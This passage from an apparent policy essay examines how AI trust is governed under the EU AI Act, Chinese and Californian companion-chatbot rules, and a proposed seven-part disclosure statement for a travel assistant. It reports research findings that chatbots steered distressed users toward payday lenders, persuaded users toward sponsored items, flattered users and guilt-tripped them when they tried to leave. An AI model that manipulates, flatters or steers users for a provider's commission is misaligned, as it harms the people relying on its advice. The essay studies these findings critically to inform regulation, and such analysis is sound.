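The EU AI Act became law in 2024. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* calls it a political statement as well as a regulatory milestone, since its first article commits the EU to promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The Act defines neither trust nor trustworthiness. It sorts AI systems mainly by risk, and its duties take effect in stages.

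| What the Act covers | Examples | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation, social scoring | None may be sold or used | Since February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Credit scoring, hiring, pricing of health insurance | Risk management, human oversight, assessment before sale | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk parts of regulated products | Safety components in lifts and toys | Much the same | From 2 August 2028 |
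| Systems that talk to people or generate content | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure | Mostly since August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Documentation; for the most powerful, risk assessment and incident reports | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission since August 2026 |

An amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the two high-risk dates from August 2026 and August 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

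The postponement delays the part of the Act that does most to make AI trustworthy. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider will have to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and then give it the CE mark. For most high-risk uses, the provider makes this assessment itself. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt until someone significantly changes their design.

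The rules for high-risk systems will require much of what is needed for trust to be warranted. Providers must state a system's accuracy, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The people who oversee it must be able to recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it. The provider must reassess the system if an unplanned change affects its compliance or if its intended purpose changes. Companies that use such systems to make decisions about people must tell those people, and in many cases must explain a decision on request. These disclosures would help people who never chose the system, although the accuracy figures for a credit-scoring system, for example, go to the bank that buys it and not to loan applicants.

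These duties probably do not apply to the traveller's assistant, because the list of high-risk uses does not include booking travel. Its provider must make clear that she is dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must avoid the prohibited practices. The Act does not require anyone to tell her how often the assistant makes mistakes, even though it can handle her passport details, calendar and payment card.

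The ban on manipulation is the Act's most direct response to induced trust, but it applies only in serious cases. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A companion app that makes a user feel guilty for leaving is manipulating her, but one more conversation is hardly a significant harm, and neither is paying 80 euros too much for a hotel room. It is also unclear whether "purposefully" could cover flattery that a model learned from users' ratings without anyone intending it.

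The Act separately bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting someone's social or economic situation. There is a stronger case for applying this ban to a chatbot that steers people in financial distress towards payday lenders, as the models in the sponsorship experiments did. Hidden hotel commissions are mainly a matter for EU consumer law, which already forbids companies to conceal payments for a higher place in search results.

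The duties for general-purpose models address larger dangers. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce risks that could affect society as a whole, and protect the models against cyberattack. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as a risk to assess. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But most of the documentation goes to regulators and companies that build on the models. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so these duties may not apply to an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face incident.

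### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues object that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act treated a system as trustworthy if its risks were acceptable. The proposal required providers to reduce the remaining risk of a high-risk system until it was "acceptable", and the final Act keeps this requirement. Whether a risk is acceptable is partly a moral question, but the Act leaves it mostly to developers, who are experts in the technology but also want to sell it.

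Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly refuses 20,000 of a million applicants, or 2 per cent, where bank clerks would wrongly refuse 4 per cent. An expert might reasonably find this acceptable. But if 5,000 of the errors affect a minority of 50,000 applicants, their error rate is 10 per cent, while everyone else's is about 1.6 per cent, so they have good reason not to trust the system. The Act requires providers to look for such biases, but someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, and the people who suffer from it have little say.

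Laux and colleagues also doubt that the Act will make people trust AI. Studies of risk have found that people who trust the institutions managing a technology tend to find its risks more acceptable, but it isn't clear which causes which. If trust leads to acceptance, the Act can reassure people about AI only if they already trust the Act and its enforcers. If acceptance leads to trust, their trust will depend more on what AI does and on their general attitude to it. In a literature search in April 2022, Laux and colleagues found only nine empirical studies of what influences citizens' trust in public institutions that use AI, and none had participants from the EU.

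One of these studies, by Naoko Aoki, suggests how a rule could induce trust. More people in Japan trusted a nursing-care plan prepared with AI when they learned that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues point out that such an assurance might raise trust even if the human had almost no influence on the outcome. The Act requires effective human oversight, but the public will find it easier to see the assurance than to judge whether the oversight works.

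A defender of the Act can reply that no law can order people to trust something, but inspectors can check how a company manages risk. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* presents the Act as infrastructure that divides the work of checking AI, so that users needn't do it all. On this view, someone who uses a certified system does more than rely on it, because the provider has given an assurance and regulators supervise the certification. This is close to what Manzini and colleagues call assured reliance. It is valuable, particularly for people who can't judge AI themselves, but it is confidence in a system of supervision rather than trust in the AI.

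The final Act also answers some of the criticism by giving affected people more of a role than the proposal did. It gives people a right to complain to a regulator and, for many high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation. Public bodies and some private companies will have to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it.

A system that poses an acceptable risk is not necessarily trustworthy. An assistant that gets one in five flight bookings wrong poses little danger to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act may be right to leave such a product to consumer law, but people still shouldn't trust it to book their flights.

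Laux and colleagues would treat trustworthiness as something providers and institutions must maintain through repeated checks and by answering to the public. They worry that the bodies that certify some high-risk systems will be lenient because providers choose and pay them. The final Act still lets providers choose. Factories in Gujarat had a similar arrangement with their auditors, who reported honestly only after researchers took the choice of auditor away from the factories.

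### Rules aimed at attachment and dependence

China and California regulate products that invite emotional attachment more directly than the EU does. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It proposed to bar providers from designing these services to cause addiction, control users psychologically or replace their social lives. Providers would also have to tell users that they were talking to AI, remind them to take a break after two hours, and let them leave without obstruction. The last requirement addresses the emotional tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using when users said goodbye.

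The draft also required providers to recognise when users were distressed or becoming dependent, and to have a person take over if someone spoke explicitly of suicide. This could save lives, but it means a provider must analyse what users confide to its product, which leaves them more exposed to the company.

Unlike most frameworks, the draft covered the withdrawal of features and would have required providers to take measures such as giving advance notice. But the rules themselves seem to have prompted some withdrawals. The South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) that the two companies were removing such agents shortly before the deadline. Users attached to an agent would have lost it much as Replika's users lost the companions they knew, though here the cause was a law against dependence.

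California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not those used only for customer service or productivity. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. They must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and publish its details. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

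SB 243 gives individuals stronger redress than most AI legislation, since anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. It does less to regulate product design. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version of the bill restricting rewards that encourage compulsive use.

Both sets of rules rely partly on reminding people that they are talking to AI, which corrects only the mistaken belief that they are talking to a person. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies influenced people's judgement just as much when they knew the replies came from AI. Replika's users also knew that their companions were software. Limits on the tactics that induce trust, such as China's rule on leaving a conversation, are therefore more promising than notices. But they are harder to enforce, because an inspector can see at once whether a notice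 is present but has to study many conversations to find a manipulative pattern.

### Trust as a policy goal

Researchers use "trustworthy" as loosely as lawmakers do. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. They excluded papers that called for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it, and only 43 of the 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" qualified. They found that research in the field often emphasises technical precision at the expense of social and ethical questions, and concluded that what counts as trustworthy depends on who has the power to define it. Toney and colleagues, whom they cite, found that policy documents and research papers emphasise different terms when discussing trustworthy AI.

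Mehrotra and colleagues note that some researchers treat trustworthiness as a property of a system and others as a person's impression of it. They used the international standard ISO/IEC TS 5723 as a benchmark, which defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This definition comes closer than the EU or NIST lists to combining a contract with checkable evidence. But it includes any expectation people have, and a system's warm manner may lead the traveller to expect a loyalty that the provider never promised.

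Policymakers often want more trust because they want people to use AI. The Commission's 2020 White Paper called lack of trust a main factor holding back wider use. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* identifies public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed. It attributes some of this resistance to earlier failures and calls for clear accountability, redress and continuous monitoring. Where people resist a system because similar ones have failed, their distrust may be warranted, and a campaign that reduced it without fixing the systems would leave them less protected.

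In a 2025 ECPR conference panel, *Worthy of Trust?*, Madalina Busuioc and Martino Maggetti argued against maximising trust in AI. They warned that trying to raise trust regardless of how well systems work could produce "manufactured trust", and said that some scepticism helps keep AI fair and accountable. According to *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), Busuioc and Maggetti developed the argument in a 2026 article, which recommends calibrated trust based on vulnerability, accountability and demonstrated trustworthiness.

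The preprint *Conditional Values* gives another reason not to make favourable opinion a target. It uses survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer. The question measured attitudes to AI rather than trust in any product, but the result suggests that a government could raise approval of AI by promoting science, without improving any AI system.

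*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) found that papers on fairness, accountability and transparency often discuss how these qualities can or should promote distrust. One concern is that a more representative dataset may lend an AI system authority it doesn't deserve. Laux and colleagues warn that attempts to build trust can also backfire, and they give an example from outside AI. A UK requirement for annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories apparently increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. But if the reports were accurate and people disliked what they learned, openness may have worked as it should.

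### The frameworks compared

The table compares the frameworks by what each specifies about trust. It omits the White House accord and the state audit bills, which mainly concern evidence. "Implied" means the answer follows from a framework's duties but is not stated in its text.

| Framework | Who is to trust whom | For what | On what evidence | What happens on change | What redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
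| 2019 EU guidelines | People and society trust AI systems and everyone behind them | Lawful, ethical and robust conduct | Developers' self-assessment, with audits | Continual reassessment | Accessible redress, with no procedure |
| NIST framework (2023) | Not stated | Seven characteristics, balanced for the intended use | The organisation's own tests, sometimes with independent assessors | Monitoring and change management | Appeals, but no compensation |
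| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The public trusts providers and regulators (implied) | Acceptable risk to health, safety and fundamental rights | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider | New assessment after a substantial unplanned change | Complaints and some explanations, but no compensation |
| EU AI Act, ordinary chatbots | Not stated | Disclosure that it is AI, and no seriously harmful manipulation | A notice to the user | No new assessment | Complaints to a regulator |
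| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Regulators and other companies trust the developer (implied) | Accurate documentation and, for the most powerful models, control of large-scale risks | Documents, tests and incident reports | Documents and risk assessments kept current | Fines, but no compensation for users |
| China's rules, as drafted in 2025 | Not stated | No designed-in dependence, and help in a crisis | Notices, and security assessments for large services | Measures such as notice before features are withdrawn | A complaints channel |
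| California's SB 243 | Not stated | Honesty about being AI, and protection for suicidal users and minors | A published procedure, and annual reports from July 2027 | Not stated | Lawsuits by injured people |

The AI Act's lack of compensation is less serious because separate laws on product liability and consumer protection can provide it. The Act also does not specify who is supposed to trust whom, and no other law in the table makes up for that. For example, a bank may take a certificate to mean that a credit-scoring system meets its technical requirements, but applicants might take it as a promise to treat them fairly.

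Even the AI Act's detailed rule on change depends on sorting systems into classes. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (2025) argues that category-based frameworks are poorly equipped to follow gradual shifts in what makes a system trustworthy. A travel assistant might at first only suggest flights, then reserve them, and eventually pay for them without asking. The traveller would depend on it more at each step, but under the Act it would remain an ordinary chatbot.

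## What governance should require to be stated

When a travel assistant that previously only suggested flights is allowed to pay for them, its provider should have to tell travellers what they can now count on the assistant to do. Seven clarifications would cover the five conditions for warranted trust. Most have precedents, but no single source proposes all seven.

| Entry | Condition | Who states it, and to whom | How a regulator could find it false | Main cost |
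|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The task and context for which the provider invites trust | Competence | The provider, to users before first use and whenever the task changes | Compare it with the provider's advertising and with logs of what the assistant does | Giving up some marketing claims |
| 2. The measured failure rate and the version tested | Competence | The provider, to users in brief and to the regulator in full | Repeat some of the tests on the version on sale | Staff time to test each version |
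| 3. Whose interests come first in a conflict | Alignment | The provider, to users and to businesses the assistant deals with | Stage conflicts and see whose interests prevail | Lost income from steering users |
| 4. The provider's conflicts of interest, and its notice of changes | The provider's conduct | The provider, to users, with its contracts going to the regulator | Inspect payments, and compare update records with the notices users received | Less commercial secrecy and slower updates |
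| 5. Who checked the claims, and with what access | Checkable evidence | The checker, to everyone | Read the checker's working papers, or have someone else repeat the check | Audit fees |
| 6. Tests of whether users' trust follows the system's reliability | Checkable evidence | The provider, to the regulator, with a summary for users | Repeat the experiment with new participants | Recruiting and paying participants |
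| 7. Who answers for failure, and how fast | Accountability | The seller, to users | Make test complaints and compare the replies with the stated deadlines | Staff, refunds and insurance |

The user's version should be short enough to read before entering card details. Auditors, consumer organisations and employers choosing an assistant for their staff would use the full version. The checker should write the fifth entry itself, because a provider might describe a brief review of a few documents as an audit. Advertising should count as part of the first entry. If a provider tells the regulator that its assistant only suggests flights but tells customers that it will "take care of everything", the regulator should hold the provider to the broader claim.

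### Finding an entry false

A provider that truthfully reports a failure rate of 10 per cent has met the requirement, and travellers can decide whether to use its assistant. Penalties should be for entries that are false, missing or out of date.

Suppose a provider states that its assistant fails on at most 1.6 per cent of trips, and an inspector runs 300 test trips. If the claim is true, the inspector should expect no more than about five failures, and would see twelve or more in fewer than one in 200 such inspections. Twelve failures would therefore be strong evidence that the claim is false. Six would be weak evidence, because a provider whose true rate was 1.6 per cent would have six or more about a third of the time.

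The inspector also needs the provider's exact test materials. Maier and colleagues found that reproducing a published rate from a paper's text alone is harder than it sounds. Providers should therefore file the instructions they gave the model, the scoring rules and the raw results.

For the third and fourth entries, *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to measure commission steering. One language model plays a travel agent working on commission. A second plays a traveller, who reads the agent's message about a package of flights and a hotel and rates how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent it seems. A fixed formula combines these ratings with the package's price and its value to the traveller to determine whether she accepts. The traveller then considers the same package from a bare factual description instead of the agent's message.

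In 143 such pairs, the agent's message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points when one model played the traveller and by 3.5 points when another did. The smaller difference could have been due to chance. But in a larger set of 270 pairs, the message turned eight refusals into acceptances and no acceptances into refusals. Liu used cases in which the traveller was already close to accepting, so the effect on ordinary bookings would probably be smaller.

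Liu leaves open whether these simulated travellers behave like real ones. The comparison may measure ordinary sales enthusiasm as well as the influence of commission. A regulator could separate the two by setting every commission to zero and keeping the sales instructions the same.

### Three published proposals

Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, fears that talk of trust in AI will weaken the word's meaning, as advertisers did with "love" by using it to sell nylons. She asks what would justify her grandmother in using an AI system to renew a passport, and suggests ten "trust pillars". Several resemble the seven entries. The passport office must own the process (accountability), and there must be practical ways to challenge a rejection (contestability) and correct an error (redress). The application must reach the passport office and nobody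 else (suitability), and officials must be able to check it against the official requirements (checkability). Her grandmother must be able to follow its progress (legibility) and show that she was the one who applied (provenance), and the system should use only the facts it needs (relevance).

A bare description of the task would omit the other two pillars. "Delegation limits" stop a system from quietly extending its own authority, and "survivability" means that people take over safely when it fails. The first entry should therefore specify what the assistant may do without asking and what happens when it stops working. Alglave's passport example doesn't include a failure rate or address a provider's commercial interests. Omitting those interests matters little for a passport office, but a travel company may earn commission on every booking.

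Ferrario defines a system's "trustworthiness profile" as the set of contracts, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, that the system has to keep. One such contract requires accuracy above 90 per cent, and another limits false positives to 7.5 per cent across demographic groups. A third requires the system to be available 99.9 per cent of the time over any 30 days (allowing about 43 minutes of interruptions in total), with no interruption longer than ten minutes. A regulator could easily check a contract like this.

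Ferrario also combines the measurements into a single level of trustworthiness. In the simplest example, a system scores 1 if its accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 if it is between 70 and 90, and 0 below that. This suits Ferrario's purpose of deciding when a changed system is still the same one, but it would serve a traveller badly because systems with 71 and 89 per cent accuracy would get the same score. When a score combines several qualities, a good result on one can also hide a bad result on another. Finding cheap fares, for example, does not make up for making payments without permission. The provider should therefore report each result separately.

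Amugongo and colleagues object to treating trust as a matter of compliance. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are formed by their relationships, and describe trust as a moral relationship that developers have to maintain with the communities they serve. They propose that these communities help decide what counts as success. For software that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics, clinicians, pharmacists and patients' representatives might agree to aim for fewer inappropriate prescriptions without delaying treatment, and to track whether constant alerts tire the staff.

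This would improve the second entry, because a failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. A provider might count a hotel with a lift as step-free, but a wheelchair user would not if there were two steps at the entrance. Amugongo and colleagues also want developers to report failures openly and to be able to restore the last stable version after a bad update. Their approach is harder to apply to a product whose customers live in 40 countries and have little in common, but the provider could at least consult the groups for whom a mistake is most serious.

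### A completed statement

The statement below is for an imaginary assistant. Every figure, deadline and arrangement in it is invented.

| Entry | The provider's statement (invented) |
|---|---|
| Task and context | Finds, reserves and pays for flights and hotels within the EU, up to the user's spending limit. Asks before buying a non-refundable ticket or changing a calendar. The provider has not tested ferries or group bookings. If the assistant stops working, staff complete the booking by phone. |
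| Failure rate and version | Version 4.2 failed on 36 of 3,000 trips based on randomly chosen real requests, or 1.2 per cent (95 per cent upper bound: 1.6). It declined a further 125 requests. On a separate set of 200 trips needing step-free rooms, it failed on 18, or 9 per cent. A failure is a wrong date, place, name or price, an unsuitable room, or any action without permission. |
| Whose interests come first | Obeying the law and being honest with hotels and airlines, then the user's instructions and interests, then the provider's income. |
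| Conflicts of interest and changes | Hotels pay the provider 5 to 15 per cent of the price. The software that ranks hotels has no access to these rates. Users get 30 days' notice of changes to tasks, charges or priorities, and same-day notice of urgent repairs. The provider tests every new model before it handles payments, and can restore the previous one. |
| Who checked | A laboratory appointed by the regulator. It had the version on sale, its logs and the commission contracts, and could interview any employee, but had no access to training data. It ran 300 trips and found five failures. |
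| Users' trust | 400 people made practice bookings, with a bonus for good results. When the share of bad recommendations rose from 5 to 25 per cent, participants went from accepting 60 per cent of the bad ones to accepting 35 per cent within two weeks. They accepted 95 per cent of good ones before the change and 92 per cent after it. |
| Who answers | The seller, including for its suppliers' mistakes. A person replies within 30 minutes if the trip starts within a day, and otherwise within two working days. The seller pays refunds within 14 days and notifies affected users within 72 hours of finding a fault. Users can appeal to an independent ombudsman. |

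Most travellers could reasonably let this assistant book an ordinary trip, but a wheelchair user should check the room herself. Other travellers should probably stay alert too, because participants in the trust test still accepted about a third of bad recommendations after two weeks with the worse version. Someone who takes 50 trips has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one failure, so frequent travellers should read the last entry closely.

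Suppose instead that the fourth entry read, "Where several hotels meet the user's request, the assistant recommends the one that pays us most." This would be honest, but it would give the traveller good reason not to trust any of the assistant's hotel recommendations. The low failure rate should not reassure her, because a more expensive hotel still counts as a success if the dates and location are right. She could sensibly use the assistant only to book a hotel she had chosen herself.

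*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that chatbots should owe users the duties of a fiduciary. A provider with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, eliminate it or refuse to provide the service. Disclosure is the cheapest option for the provider, but it protects only people who read it and can act on it.

### Whether people use what they are told

Very few people read standard terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies for *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

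People may also notice a warning and still be influenced. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
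| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |

The warning and labels made a difference small enough to be chance. Stopping the chatbot from persuading people would apparently protect them much better than telling them about the persuasion. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so participants lost little by being steered toward them. A traveller might pay more attention to a label if ignoring it cost her 80 euros.

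Warnings about flattery have a similar weakness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a flattering chatbot about a real conflict. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the conflict. The experiment could have missed a small effect on how right people felt, but it is still a good reason for the sixth entry to record what users do with advice as well as how much trust they report.

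*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites evidence that labels help people choose healthier food and more efficient appliances, though it found no evidence yet on energy labels for AI. Appliance labels probably help because a shopper can compare two fridges on one scale before she buys, whereas a banner saying "This chatbot is AI" gives her nothing to compare. Failure rates and commission policies would be more useful if every travel assistant reported them in the same format, because a comparison website could then compare the assistants for her.

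Even detailed disclosures to professionals may achieve little. US rules require developers of certified health-record software to supply "model cards" for its predictive AI tools. The cards, which California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares to nutrition labels, cover a tool's intended use, known risks, training data and outside validation. The federal health department's technology office, ONC, has proposed abolishing the requirement. According to Healthcare Dive, ONC knows of no public evidence that the requirement has improved patient care, for example by leading to the removal of deficient algorithms.

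This is a fair criticism of the rule, but it may mean only that nobody measured the rule's effects. Lawmakers who adopt the seven entries should also fund a study of whether the entries change what buyers choose or what providers do, and set a date for dropping any that have no effect. An entry can be useful even if no traveller reads it, because it gives inspectors and courts a definite claim to test.

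### Gaming, cost and secrecy

Providers will try to improve the published figures without improving the assistant. Suppose the assistant fails on 1 per cent of 900 easy requests and 20 per cent of 100 hard ones, which makes 29 failures in 1,000 requests, or 2.9 per cent. If it declines all the hard requests, its failure rate on those it accepts is 1 per cent, although it is no better at booking and now turns away a tenth of requests. The completed statement therefore also gives the number of requests the assistant declined.

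Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that companies tend to treat a minimum standard as the goal. They also report METR's view that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers accountable. Inspectors should therefore test the product on sale through ordinary accounts, base the tests on recent requests, and change some of them each year. Some providers would still game the tests, but doing so would be harder and would expose them to a penalty for a false statement.

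The burden on small companies is a more serious objection, because much of the cost is fixed. A 60,000-euro audit costs 3 cents per customer for a company with two million customers, but 30 euros per customer for one with 2,000. Governments take such costs seriously. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposal would remove 34 of 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and ONC expects it to save 1.53 billion dollars in total. Those savings cover much more than model cards, so they don't measure what model cards cost.

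Sharing the work of testing seems better than exempting small companies altogether, which would leave their customers unprotected. A model's developer could supply test results for the model, an industry body could maintain a common set of test trips, and the small company would test only what it had added.

Publishing details such as a list of messages that trick an assistant into paying strangers can help attackers. A provider should give such findings to the regulator in confidence and publish them after fixing the fault. But a criminal learns almost nothing useful from a failure rate or a refund deadline. Alglave points out that Arm, the chip designer where she works, publishes how its processors must behave without revealing how it builds them. Amugongo and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could keep their code secret while publishing summaries of their training data and the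 reasons for their design choices. The regulator should decide what stays confidential, since a provider could otherwise cite security to hide an embarrassing result.

### Compliance, and the word "trust"

Amugongo and colleagues argue that standards and audits alone cannot create trust, and that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that complies with every rule. They are right, but the seven entries can be useful without persuading anyone to trust the system. For example, a traveller might read the statement and decide to book her own hotels.

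Some philosophers would go further and remove the word "trust" from policy. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) proposes, as Mark Ryan does, that policymakers pursue "reliable AI" instead. A law that referred only to safety and reliability would not suggest that software cares about its users. It would also give companies less reason to advertise compliance as proof that their products deserve trust.

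Reliability covers too little. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes it as a system operating correctly over time under expected conditions, and a travel assistant could meet that standard while favouring the hotels that pay its provider most. The word "trustworthiness" may also be hard to remove. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that the EU's 2019 guidelines have strongly influenced how people measure the trustworthiness of AI, whether or not the concept makes philosophical sense.

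Lawmakers could still leave "trust" out of every binding clause, as long as they kept separate duties on conflicts of interest, notice of changes and responsibility for failure. Six of the seven entries in the completed statement do not use the word, and the other uses it for something researchers can measure in people. A company that advertises its assistant as "trustworthy" should have to state what the assistant can be trusted to do.

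### Law, standards and voluntary measures

Law is most needed where honesty would cost the provider money. It should require the statement, punish false entries, name the company responsible for failures and set deadlines for notifying users. It should also give a regulator access to the product and its records. Since labels did so little in Salvi and colleagues' experiments, the law should forbid providers to let payments affect advice that they present as impartial. American regulators may already have part of this power. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes a Federal Trade Commission policy that treats an advert as deceptive if it misleads consumers into believing it is independent or impartial.

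Technical standards are better suited than laws to define a failed booking and set the number of test trips and the format of the statement, because experts can revise a standard faster than a parliament can amend a law. The experts should also develop a method for the sixth entry. Researchers have measured over-reliance in experiments, but there is no agreed way to test whether trust in a product follows its reliability. These tests should stay voluntary until there is an agreed method. The law could then require them for assistants that spend money or give medical or financial advice.

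Companies can decide for themselves whether to offer longer notice periods, involve communities in design or collect evidence of wider benefits. A travel provider could also show a neutral comparison table by default, since users in Maier and colleagues' experiments mostly avoided sponsored recommendations by asking for such a table.

Low-stakes products need much less. Suppose an app that suggests walking routes handles 10,000 requests a year, gets 5 per cent of them wrong, and each mistake costs a walker 2 euros' worth of time. The total harm is 1,000 euros a year, far too little to justify a 60,000-euro audit. The provider could just state what the app is for, who runs it and whether anyone pays to appear on a route. The full statement should be required for assistants that can spend money, take actions that are hard to reverse, or advise on health or personal finances, and for products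 that invite emotional dependence. An app that gained any of these functions would need the full statement before users could turn them on.

Even a small product should disclose who pays it, because losses too small for any one user to notice can add up. If a popular assistant steered 10 million bookings a year to hotels that cost 1 euro more, its users would lose 10 million euros, and hardly any of them would have a reason to complain.
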